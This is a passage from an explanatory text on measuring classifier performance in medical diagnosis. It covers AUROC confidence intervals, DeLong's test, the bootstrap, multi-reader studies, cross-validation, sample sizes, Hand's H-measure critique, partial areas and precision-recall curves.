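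SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (*n*₁ − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

Q₁ is the probability that two random diseased patients both score higher than the same random healthy patient, and Q₂ is the probability that one random diseased patient scores higher than two random healthy patients. If the results of pairs that share a patient were independent, Q₁ and Q₂ would both equal θ², so Q₁ − θ² and Q₂ − θ² are the covariances between those results. Researchers can calculate Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores. For planning a study before any scores exist, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which are exact if the scores follow negative exponential distributions.

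For an AUROC of 0.90, these give Q₁ − θ² = 0.0082 and Q₂ − θ² = 0.0426. The table applies them to 1,000 patients.

| Diseased | Healthy | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 960 | 0.033 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 980 | 0.046 | 0.81 to 0.99 |

Recruiting more healthy patients would barely reduce the standard error in the last row. It would still be 0.046 with 100,000 of them, because the largest term in the formula, roughly (Q₂ − θ²)/*n*₁, depends on the number of diseased patients and not on the number of healthy ones. The ADNEX data are close to the ideal balance, and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 would have a standard error of about 0.01.

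Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the score distributions hardly affects the standard error, but this is much less true when the groups differ in size. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the standard error would still be about 0.010 with 500 diseased patients, but with 20 it would be 0.034 instead of 0.046. It is therefore better to calculate Q₁ and Q₂ from the actual scores when there are few diseased patients.

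The symmetric interval can also be wrong. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, estimated areas were skewed towards 0.5, especially when the true area was close to 1. They check the interval by calculating how many independent pairs would give the same standard error, and distrust it if fewer than five of those pairs would be misranked. The last row of the table gives 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.046², or about 42 pairs, of which about four would be misranked, so its symmetric interval fails the check. An exact binomial interval for 42 pairs runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.97.

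### Comparing two classifiers on the same patients

Hall (2026), in *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI*, describes a test on 158 women, with 21 malignant findings. The AUROC was 0.767 for the model and 0.913 for the radiologists. Hall gives no confidence intervals, but the planning formula gives standard errors of about 0.063 and 0.043. If the two AUROCs came from separate groups of women, the confidence interval for their difference of 0.146 would be from just below zero to 0.30.

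But both figures come from the same women. If the sample happened to include several tumours that were hard to see, both AUROCs would probably be lower, and much of that bad luck would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. With *r* for the correlation between the two estimates,

SE²(difference) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × *r* × SE(A) × SE(B)

If *r* were 0.5, the interval would narrow to 0.04–0.26, which excludes zero. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up article, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for estimating *r* under the binormal model.

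DeLong's test, published in 1988, estimates the correlation from the scores without assuming any distribution. For each diseased patient, it calculates the share of healthy patients with a lower score. In the previous section's example, these shares are 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.5 for the four diseased patients. For each healthy patient, it calculates the share of diseased patients with a higher score, which gives 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.833, the AUROC. Dividing the variance of each list by its length and adding the results gives the variance of the AUROC, 0.0139 + 0.0069 = 0.0208. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.144.

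A second classifier produces two more lists for the same patients. The covariances between matching lists show how much the two AUROCs vary together. The test then divides the difference between the AUROCs by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

Two AUROCs should be compared using the interval for their difference, not by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes an AI system's AUROC of 0.93 as "significantly higher" than the consultants' 0.90. But the interval for the difference was −0.01 to 0.05, with a P value of 0.21, so the data are compatible with no difference.

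### When DeLong's test fails

The test relies on a large-sample approximation. For the ten patients, it gives an interval of 0.55 to 1.12, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. If all four diseased patients had scored higher than all six healthy ones, every share would be 1 and the standard error would be zero, even though ten patients cannot prove that the classifier is perfect.

Nested models cause a different problem. Two models are nested if one has all the predictors of the other plus at least one more, such as cancer models with and without a blood marker. If researchers fit both models and compare their AUROCs on the same patients, the larger model has an advantage because it can adapt more to those patients' peculiarities. If the new marker is worthless, the two models also rank patients almost identically, and the tiny difference between their AUROCs need not follow a normal distribution.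 *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* therefore recommends testing the marker within the regression model, for example with a likelihood ratio test.

*On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* treats the problem as narrower, because DeLong's method can be used even for nested models if both models were fixed before the test and the test patients are new. The two positions are largely compatible, since a likelihood ratio test shows whether the marker adds information in the data used to build the model, while DeLong's test compares two finished models in new patients.

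### The bootstrap

The bootstrap, which produced the earlier intervals for ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity, uses repeated sampling instead of formulas. For the AUROC, a computer would draw a thousand or more samples with replacement from the 894 women, calculate the area in each, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. To compare two classifiers, it would draw each patient together with both scores, so that the scores stay paired.

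The bootstrap also works for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10%, and its interval cannot go above 1. With a reasonable number of patients, the results are usually close to those of the formulas. *A diagnostic prediction model for cardiovascular diseases (CVDs) in patients with psoriasis* gives an interval of 0.750 to 0.886 for its model's AUROC, and 0.757 to 0.901 from 500 bootstrap samples. But the bootstrap only reuses the scores already in the study, so if there are just 20 diseased patients, it cannot show how others might have scored. If the original scores separate the two groups perfectly, every bootstrap sample has an AUROC of 1 and the interval has no width, as with DeLong's method.

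### When the readers are a sample too

A study of radiologists has a second source of chance, because other radiologists would have read the same scans differently. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several readers each interpret many patients' scans, and the analysis treats both the readers and the patients as samples from larger populations. The usual analysis is the Obuchowski-Rockette method, which describes the AUROC of reader *j* using imaging method *i* as

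AUROC*ᵢⱼ* = μ + τ*ᵢ* + R*ⱼ* + (τR)*ᵢⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*

Here μ is the overall average, τ*ᵢ* the effect of the imaging method and R*ⱼ* the reader's general skill. The term (τR)*ᵢⱼ* covers readers who do unusually well or badly with one of the methods, and ε*ᵢⱼ* is the error that comes from having only a sample of patients. These errors are correlated because everyone reads the same scans. If *r* readers use both methods, the variance of the difference between the two average AUROCs is

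(2/*r*) × [σ²(τR) + σ²(ε) − Cov₁ + (*r* − 1)(Cov₂ − Cov₃)]

Cov₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors with the two methods, Cov₂ between two readers' errors with the same method, and Cov₃ between two readers' errors with different methods. As the number of readers grows, the variance approaches 2(Cov₂ − Cov₃), which only more patients can reduce. The term σ²(τR)/*r* shrinks with more readers but not with more patients. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes software that calculates the sample size such a study needs.

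General skill drops out of the formula because the same people use both methods, so it would remain if each method had its own readers. *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI in Women* used both designs. The same four readers interpreted mammograms with and without contrast, but a separate group of four interpreted the MRI scans, so a difference between mammography and MRI could partly reflect a difference in skill between the groups.

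*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2026), known as PANORAMA, used a much larger panel of 68 radiologists from 40 centres in 12 countries. They read CT scans from 391 patients, 144 of whom had pancreatic cancer. The AI system had an AUROC of 0.92 (95% interval 0.89 to 0.94), compared with an average of 0.88 (0.85 to 0.91) for the radiologists. The researchers had planned to test first whether the AI was at most 0.05 worse and then whether it was better, and it passed both tests (P = 0.001 for superiority). The two intervals overlap slightly, but this is compatible with a significant difference because the AI and the radiologists assessed the same patients.

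In the full test set of 1,130 patients, 406 of them with cancer, the AI's interval was narrower, at 0.90 to 0.93. These intervals account only for chance variation in which patients and readers were sampled. Hunsaker, Osta and Virostko (2026), in *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, point out that the radiologists had no clinical history, earlier scans or laboratory results, and that only 6% of the tumours were at the earliest stage (T1). The study is good evidence that the AI outperforms the average radiologist who has only the scan, but the result may not hold in normal working conditions or for small tumours.

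### Cross-validation

Researchers without a separate test set often use cross-validation. They split the patients into, say, four groups called folds, train a classifier on three of them and use it to score the fourth. They repeat this until every patient has a score from a classifier that did not train on that patient. They must then choose whether to calculate one AUROC from all the scores together or calculate one for each fold and average them.

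Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show how much the AUROC can depend on whether it is averaged across folds or calculated from the pooled scores. They used four-fold cross-validation to classify news texts, of which 38, or 2.5%, belonged to the class of interest. The AUROCs in the folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%. When they pooled the scores, the AUROC was 80%.

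This happened because each fold has its own classifier, and the four classifiers' scores were not on the same scale. In two of the folds, the scores were shifted well away from the others, so a high score in one fold could be ordinary in another. With four equal folds, about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled curve are made up of texts from different folds. A pooled figure of 80% implies that only about 76% of those pairs were in the right order.

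Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the folds' AUROCs, unless the aim is to penalise classifiers whose scores aren't comparable across folds. Each fold then needs cases from both classes, since a fold without any diseased patients has no AUROC. For F1, which combines precision and recall, they instead recommend adding up the true positives and errors across folds and calculating F1 from the totals. This method was almost unbiased in simulations where they knew the true value. In one example, it gave an F1 of 58%, while averaging the folds' F1 values gave 69% and averaging precision and recall first gave 73%.

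Averaging gives a sensible estimate, but it doesn't make the folds independent. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their patients. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies in high-impact journals that compared models across folds, and found that 97% used tests that ignored this dependence.

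Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same expected performance. A valid test should find a difference between such models at most 5% of the time. Paired *t*-tests and Wilcoxon tests found one about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% after 30 rounds. DeLong's test, which they tried on one data set, gave 21% and 77%. Repeating cross-validation makes the estimate more stable, but these tests count every repetition as new evidence even though the patients are the same. Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which repeatedly splits the data in half to estimate the dependence between results directly. It gave the best overall balance of false positives, power and interval accuracy among the 13 tests they compared.

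### How many patients does a validation study need?

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without. *Development and internal-external validation of a risk prediction model for acute pain* used it to set a minimum of 400 patients, because the researchers expected about a quarter to have the outcome. Newer methods calculate the sample size from the precision researchers want. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. With an expected AUROC of 0.77 and a prevalence of 43%, a confidence interval 0.1 wide requires 347 patients, 149 of whom deteriorate. At a prevalence of 2%, the same formula gives about 4,300 patients, including about 86 cases.

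Other measures often need a larger sample than the AUROC. For the same model, Whittle and colleagues report a minimum of 949 patients for the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme or too moderate, and 933 for the NPV at a threshold of 10%. The minimum for sensitivity at that threshold is only 42 patients, including about 19 who deteriorate, which is misleadingly low. With an expected sensitivity of 0.988, the model would miss nobody in about four in five studies of that size, and the simple formula would then give an interval of zero width. Whittle and colleagues caution that the formula is unreliable near 0 and 1, and they use the largest minimum across all the measures.

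These calculations treat the expected performance as known, and even if it is right, the interval in a particular study can be wider than planned. In *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026) instead simulate many possible studies, each with a plausible value for the model's true performance. For the same COVID-19 model and slightly different inputs, 351 patients give an AUROC interval 0.1 wide on average, and 399 give a 90% chance that the interval will be no wider than 0.1. The same assurance for the calibration slope requires 1,181 patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues settle on 522, because more than doubling the sample to 1,181 would add little to the expected clinical benefit.

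Comparing two classifiers can take more patients than measuring one. Hanley and McNeil consider two classifiers with true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, tested on separate groups of patients. They calculate that a one-sided test needs 176 diseased and 176 healthy patients per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both classifiers were tested on the same patients and the correlation between their AUROC estimates were 0.5, each would need roughly half as many patients, and the same patients would serve for both.

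## When does the area under the ROC curve mislead?

Two classifiers with equal AUROCs may not be equally useful, even if a study has enough patients to estimate both areas precisely, because the area averages sensitivity over all false positive rates.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose tests A and B each give only two scores, high and low. A has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, while B has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60. Each ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the test's operating point, and the area under such a curve is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Both tests therefore have an AUROC of 0.75.

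| False positive rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A clinic can reach the points on the straight lines only by selecting some patients at random. For example, to lower B's false positive rate from 0.40 to 0.10, it would have to follow up only a random quarter of the high scorers, which would also lower sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.225.

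Among 1,000 patients, 200 of them diseased, A misses 80 cases and raises 80 false alarms. B misses only 20 cases but raises 320 false alarms. Replacing A with B finds 60 more cases but raises 240 more false alarms, or four for each extra case. Although the two areas are equal, B is the better choice if a missed case is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and A is better if it is less.

If one curve lies above another everywhere, its classifier is at least as good whatever the costs, and the areas rank the two correctly. But curves often cross. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that researchers usually compare classifiers of similar quality, often small variations on one model, and similar curves are unlikely to stay in the same order throughout. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, in which a single classifier was best at every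 point in only one of ten data sets.

### The ROC convex hull

The convex hull shows which classifiers are worth keeping when curves cross. It follows the path of a string stretched tightly over both curves from the bottom left corner of the graph to the top right. For A and B, the string touches A's operating point at (0.10, 0.60) and B's at (0.40, 0.90), and passes well above the curves' crossing point.

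The slope of each stretch of string corresponds to a cost ratio. Write *c* for the cost of a false positive and 1 − *c* for the cost of a false negative, so that the two add up to 1, and *p* for the prevalence as before. Moving right by a small step on the graph adds false positives at a cost of *c*(1 − *p*) per unit, while moving up saves (1 − *c*)*p* per unit. The two cancel out along a line with slope

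slope = *c*(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *c*)*p*]

The stretch between A and B has a slope of 1. At a prevalence of 20%, this gives *c* = 0.2, the four-to-one ratio found by counting. The other two stretches show when neither test is worth using. It is better to call everyone positive if a missed case is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and nobody positive if a false alarm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed case.

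A classifier whose curve never touches the hull is not the best choice at any cost ratio. *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning* (Flach, 2019) notes that points on the straight line joining two classifiers on the hull can also be achieved, by choosing at random which classifier to use for each patient. Randomly assigning half the patients to A and half to B gives a false positive rate of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.75. At that false positive rate, A alone would have a sensitivity of 0.67 and B alone 0.56.

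A single curve can also dip below its own convex hull. In the ten-patient example, thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 lie in these dips. If both kinds of error are given positive weight, only thresholds of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 can minimize the weighted total of errors. The area under the hull is 0.896, compared with 0.833 under the curve itself. Some of this gain is bound to be luck, because the same ten patients determine both the dips and the hull that removes them.

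### Hand's objection

Crossing curves are a well-known weakness of any single summary. Hand's main objection goes further, and applies even if the curves are smooth and have no dips. It starts from a doctor who will know the costs when using the classifier and will choose the threshold that minimises the total loss. At a cost *c*, the loss per patient is

L(*c*) = *c*(1 − *p*) × false positive rate + (1 − *c*)*p* × (1 − sensitivity)

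The best threshold is the score at which the probability of disease equals *c*. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, *c* is 0.1, and the doctor should act on any patient with at least a 10% chance of disease.

The researcher evaluating the classifier usually doesn't know *c* yet, since it may depend on the clinic, the treatments available and the patients. The researcher can reasonably average the minimum loss over the plausible values of *c*, giving more weight to the more likely values. Hand showed that the AUROC amounts to such an average, with a particular set of weights.

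To see which weights, convert every score to the true probability of disease among patients with that score. This leaves the curve unchanged as long as it has no dips. Let *f*₁ and *f*₀ be the densities of these probabilities among diseased and healthy patients, and *f* = *p* *f*₁ + (1 − *p*) *f*₀ the density among all patients. Because the scores are true probabilities, *c* *f*(*c*) = *p* *f*₁(*c*) and (1 − *c*) *f*(*c*) = (1 − *p*) *f*₀(*c*). Using *f* as the weights then gives

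∫ L(*c*) *f*(*c*) d*c* = *p*(1 − *p*) ∫ [*f*₁(*c*) × false positive rate + *f*₀(*c*) × (1 − sensitivity)] d*c*

Each of the two terms in the integral is the probability that a random healthy patient scores higher than a random diseased one, which is 1 − AUROC. The average loss is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC), and ranking classifiers by AUROC is the same as ranking them by this average.

The problem is that *f* is the distribution of the classifier's own scores, so each classifier has different weights. Tests A and B show how much the weights can differ. At a prevalence of 20%, a high score on A means a 60% chance of disease and a low score means a 10% chance. One patient in five has a high score, so the AUROC puts a fifth of the weight on *c* = 0.60 and the rest on *c* = 0.10.

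| Test | Weight | *c* | Relative harm | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 | False alarm 1.5 times as bad | 0.080 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | Missed case 9 times as bad | 0.080 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | Missed case 1.8 times as bad | 0.128 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.04 | Missed case 24 times as bad | 0.032 |

Both averages come to 0.080, as they must when the AUROCs are equal. But no cost ratio appears in both halves of the table, even though how bad it is to miss a cancer depends on the disease and the patient, not on which test the clinic uses. Hand likens the AUROC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

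Hand believed in 2009 that nobody had noticed this problem, but he and his co-author later credited Hilden, who described it in 1991. The argument also doesn't depend on costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, reach the same conclusion by averaging the proportion of correct classifications over possible thresholds. A doctor who expects to act at a 90% probability of disease when using logistic regression should expect to act at the same probability when using a random forest.

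### The H-measure

Hand's alternative keeps the averaging but uses the same weights *w*(*c*) for every classifier. If L is the average minimum loss under these weights and L_max is the same average for a classifier that can't separate the groups at all, then

H = 1 − L / L_max

With a useless classifier, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to call everyone positive when *c* is below the prevalence and nobody positive when it is above. L_max is the average loss under this policy. H is 0 for a useless classifier and 1 for a perfect one. A value of 0.3 means that the classifier removes 30% of the expected loss.

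Ideally, researchers would choose the weights from what they know about the disease. For those who can't, Hand proposed a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetric hump that peaks where the two errors are equally bad. This suits rare diseases poorly, because missing a case is then usually much worse than a false alarm. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore replaced it with Beta(1 + *p*, 2 − *p*), which peaks at *c* = *p*. (They say that this reduces to Beta(2, 2) when the groups are equal in size, but their formula gives the flatter Beta(1.5, 1.5).)

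For tests A and B at a prevalence of 20%, the choice of weights decides the winner:

| Weights | Peak at *c* = | H for A | H for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 2), the 2009 default | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Beta(1.2, 1.8), the 2012 default | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Beta(2, 10) | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Test A scores higher under both defaults, but a researcher who thinks a missed case is probably about nine times as bad as a false alarm might choose the third set of weights, which gives B a slightly higher score. The H-measure applies the same weights to both tests, but it can't determine which weights are right. Unlike the AUROC, it also changes with prevalence.

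Hand's example from real data compares two models of bank customers. The second model was better by AUROC (0.591 against 0.567), but the first was better by H (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were close to useless, though, and the differences were small enough to be chance. The example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but it is weak evidence that such reversals matter among classifiers good enough to use.

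### A coherent reading of the area

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that users choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold for one set of patients may not be the best for the next. An average of minimum losses is therefore too optimistic.

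They suppose instead that someone picks a patient at random and uses that patient's score as the threshold. The costs vary independently of this choice. Flach and his co-authors combine the cost ratio and the prevalence into one number between 0 and 1 and treat all its values as equally likely, whichever classifier is in use. The expected loss is then

expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

If the threshold is chosen at random, the expected loss always falls as the AUROC rises, and the weights on the misclassification costs no longer depend on the classifier. But this is an odd way to choose thresholds. Even a classifier that ranks every patient correctly has an expected loss of 0.25, because a random threshold often misclassifies some of them. A doctor who followed this rule would not lower the threshold on learning that missed cases were worse than previously thought.

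Flach and colleagues also argue that the H-measure is less new than it looks. Drummond and Holte's 2006 cost curve plots minimum loss against the same combination of costs and prevalence. H is a rescaled area under a version of that curve that puts costs alone on the horizontal axis and weights them by a Beta distribution instead of equally. Flach and colleagues consider neither change better justified than the original.

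In their 2013 reply, Hand and Anagnostopoulos grant that the AUROC is coherent in one realistic situation, where a screening service can follow up only a fixed share of the people it tests. The service follows up the highest scorers, so the probability at which it acts can reasonably differ between classifiers. But if the share is known, sensitivity at that share is the natural measure. If it is unknown, using the AUROC treats every share as equally likely, from almost nobody to almost everybody. They conclude that the AUROC is either incoherent or inappropriate as a measure of classification performance.

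The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people set thresholds. Hand assumes that users will know how harmful each type of error is and can find the matching threshold, while Flach and his co-authors assume that thresholds are set without regard to those harms. Clinical practice with ADNEX is closer to Hand's picture. Van Calster and colleagues report that doctors from several countries weighed harm and benefit and put the acceptable thresholds between 5% and 40%. An average that also covers thresholds of 2% or 90% includes decisions that none of them would make. But choosing a threshold of 10% on these grounds leads to the least expected harm only if the model's probabilities are accurate, and Flach and his co-authors are right that they often aren't.

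Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) link several common measures to different methods of choosing a threshold, and advise picking the method that fits what the user will know. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, call the AUROC "perfectly valid and useful" as a measure of how well scores separate two groups, a use that Hand never criticised. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, warn that a ranking of classifiers based on many thresholds, including one from the H-measure, may not hold at the single threshold a clinic adopts.

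Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, restate Hand's objection in terms of prevalence. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its AUROC reflects its accuracy averaged over populations with different prevalences, and the model's own scores again determine the weights. They propose fixing the costs, setting a lowest and highest plausible prevalence, and averaging performance only between those limits.

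### The partial area

An older remedy is to keep the ROC curve but measure only the part that a clinic might use. For false positive rates up to a limit *e*, the partial area is

pAUC = ∫₀ᵉ sensitivity(*x*) d*x*

where *x* is the false positive rate. Its size depends on *e*, so the raw number is hard to read. The diagonal has a partial area of *e*²/2 and a perfect classifier has one of *e*. McClish, in *Analyzing a portion of the ROC curve* (1989), rescaled it so that these two become 0.5 and 1:

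rescaled pAUC = ½ × [1 + (pAUC − *e*²/2) / (*e* − *e*²/2)]

With a limit of 0.10, test A has a partial area of 0.030 and test B has 0.011. The rescaled values are 0.63 and 0.53, a difference that the full areas did not show.

Restricting the area to low false positive rates makes the most sense in screening. When the disease is rare, few programmes could cope with the false alarms from a false positive rate of even 10%, yet nine tenths of the horizontal axis lies beyond this point. Where sensitivity matters most, researchers can instead set a minimum sensitivity and measure only the area under the curve above that level. For ADNEX, whose full AUROC is 0.91, Van Calster and colleagues calculate a partial area of 0.14 above a sensitivity of 0.80. The largest possible value is 0.20, so the model's average specificity over that range is about 0.70.

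They include this figure only as an illustration, because they consider any such minimum "insupportable". How much sensitivity is worth having depends on the specificity that comes with it and on the prevalence, so a fixed requirement, such as at least 90% sensitivity, can exclude the better test. For tests A and B, suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. At a prevalence of 20%, B is the better test. At 5%, A misses 20 cases per 1,000 patients and raises 95 false alarms, while B misses 5 and raises 380. With each missed case counted as nine false alarms, A's total is 275 and B's is 425. A minimum sensitivity of 0.80 would have ruled out A's operating point at both prevalences, even though A is the better test at 5%.

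Comparing partial areas can also lead a clinic to choose the wrong test, even when the areas cover only the false positive rates it can tolerate. A has the larger partial area for every limit below 1, because it leads at low false positive rates and B's area doesn't catch up until the rate reaches 1. A clinic that could tolerate rates up to 0.5 would therefore choose A by partial area, even though at a rate of 0.4 B finds 90% of cases and A finds 73%.

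Van Calster and colleagues' objection is weaker when capacity limits the false positive rate. In screening for a rare disease, nearly everyone who tests positive is healthy, so a programme that can follow up 5% of people can't have a false positive rate much above 5%, however harmful each type of error is. A partial area up to that limit averages sensitivity over capacities the programme could realistically have. Once the capacity is known, though, the sensitivity at the corresponding false positive rate is more informative.

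## Should precision-recall curves replace ROC curves when disease is rare?

If a clinic can follow up only a few of the people it screens, its doctors need to know what share of those few have the disease. This share is called precision, or PPV. Precision depends on prevalence, so a ROC curve doesn't show it. A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall, another name for sensitivity, on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold.

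The table uses the same ten patients as before, four of whom have the disease. It gives the precision as the threshold drops to each diseased patient's score, first for the original ten patients and then with ten copies of every healthy patient. The copies share a score, so the threshold passes all ten at once.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision, 6 healthy patients | Precision, 60 healthy patients |
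|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/13 = 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4/34 = 0.12 |

Average precision, the usual summary of the curve, weights the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall there:

average precision = Σ (recall*ₖ* − recall*ₖ*₋₁) × precision*ₖ*

Each diseased patient adds 0.25 to recall, so average precision here is the mean of the precision column, which is 0.83 for the original patients and 0.59 with the copies. The AUROC is 0.833 both times, and its closeness to the first average precision is a coincidence. Many authors use average precision as the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), but other ways of calculating that area can give quite different results.

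At the lowest threshold everyone tests positive, so precision equals the prevalence. A classifier that scores patients at random has roughly this precision at every threshold, so in a large sample its AUPRC equals the prevalence. Its AUROC is 0.5 at any prevalence. In small samples the AUPRC baseline is higher. Across random rankings of the original ten patients, the average precision has a mean of 0.53, although the prevalence is 0.40, because a diseased patient who is ranked first contributes a precision of 1.

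Van Calster and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.89 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.91) for ADNEX, close to its AUROC of 0.91. But almost half of the women studied had cancer. With the same AUROC and a prevalence of 5%, the AUPRC would be only about 0.5 under the equal-spread binormal model.

### The case for replacement

Much of the enthusiasm for precision-recall curves goes back to *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006), in which Davis and Goadrich warned that ROC curves can look too optimistic when one class greatly outnumbers the other. With 100 healthy people for every diseased one, a false positive rate of 5% lies close to the left edge of the ROC graph, yet it means five false alarms for every diseased person in the sample. On an imbalanced cancer detection data set, two algorithms had similar ROC curves that looked nearly optimal, but their precision-recall curves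 showed that one was clearly better and that there was still a lot of room for improvement.

The two graphs nevertheless contain the same information. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a fixed data set, each point on one curve corresponds to a point on the other with the same confusion matrix, except where recall is zero. They also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve lies on or above another's everywhere, so does its precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can therefore rank two classifiers differently only if the classifiers' curves cross.

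When two classifiers' curves cross, the AUROC and AUPRC can disagree sharply about which is better. Davis and Goadrich drew curves for two classifiers with 20 positive and 2,000 negative cases. The first had an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and the second had 0.875 and 0.038. The first ranked over half of the positive cases near the top of the list, which raises the AUPRC much more than the AUROC.

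Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the same point in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, using simulated scores for 1,000 positive cases and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Two of their classifiers have equal AUROCs but differ in early retrieval, which is how well they perform among the highest-scoring cases. The values below are derived from their score distributions.

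| | Good early retrieval | Poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 1% | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| False positive rate at a sensitivity of 95% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| AUPRC with 1,000 negatives | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| AUPRC with 10,000 negatives | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At one operating point, the classifier with poor early retrieval finds 500 of the positives in both datasets, but it raises 160 false alarms in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Its precision drops from 76% to 24%, while its point on the ROC curve stays the same. Saito and Rehmsmeier conclude that ROC plots can mislead readers who take a high specificity to mean that most positive results are correct.

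Saito and Rehmsmeier also retested five programs that search for genes of microRNAs, short molecules that regulate other genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, a prevalence of 0.8%. RNAmicro had the best AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the best AUPRC, 0.106, and could find about a quarter of the genes with a precision of about a quarter. A biologist with time to check only a hundred candidates would do better with MiRFinder. They describe the other four programs as close to random, which is too harsh on RNAmicro. Its AUPRC is more than six times the baseline, and it finds the most genes over a wide range of false positive rates, so it would be the better choice for discarding unlikely candidates.

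The argument for precision is strongest when only a short list of top-ranked cases can be followed up. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) imagine a researcher who has 100,000 antibody sequences and the budget to produce 100 of them. How a model orders the other 99,900 makes no difference to the experiment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a model with an AUROC of 0.7695 caught fewer cases than one with an AUROC of 0.7471 at the smallest review capacity considered.

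Even here, the AUPRC may not be the right summary. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) deals with detection tasks in which false alarms must stay below a fixed share of all detections. It rejects the AUROC for the reason Davis and Goadrich gave, and the AUPRC because it averages precision over levels of recall. It proposes instead to average recall over the shares of false alarms that a user might tolerate.

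### What happens when healthy patients are added

Despite their example of the 100 antibodies, Richardson and colleagues argue that researchers have misread the difference between the curves. They simulated three classifiers. Scores for negative cases came from a normal distribution with mean 0, and scores for positive cases from one with mean 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the classifier. Each data set had 10,000 cases, with one positive case for every 1, 9 or 99 negative ones, and they repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUROC was the same at all three ratios, and the three kept their order, but the AUPRC fell steeply as positive cases became rarer. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which multiplying the number of negative cases by nineteen lowers the average precision from 0.918 to 0.463 without changing the AUROC.

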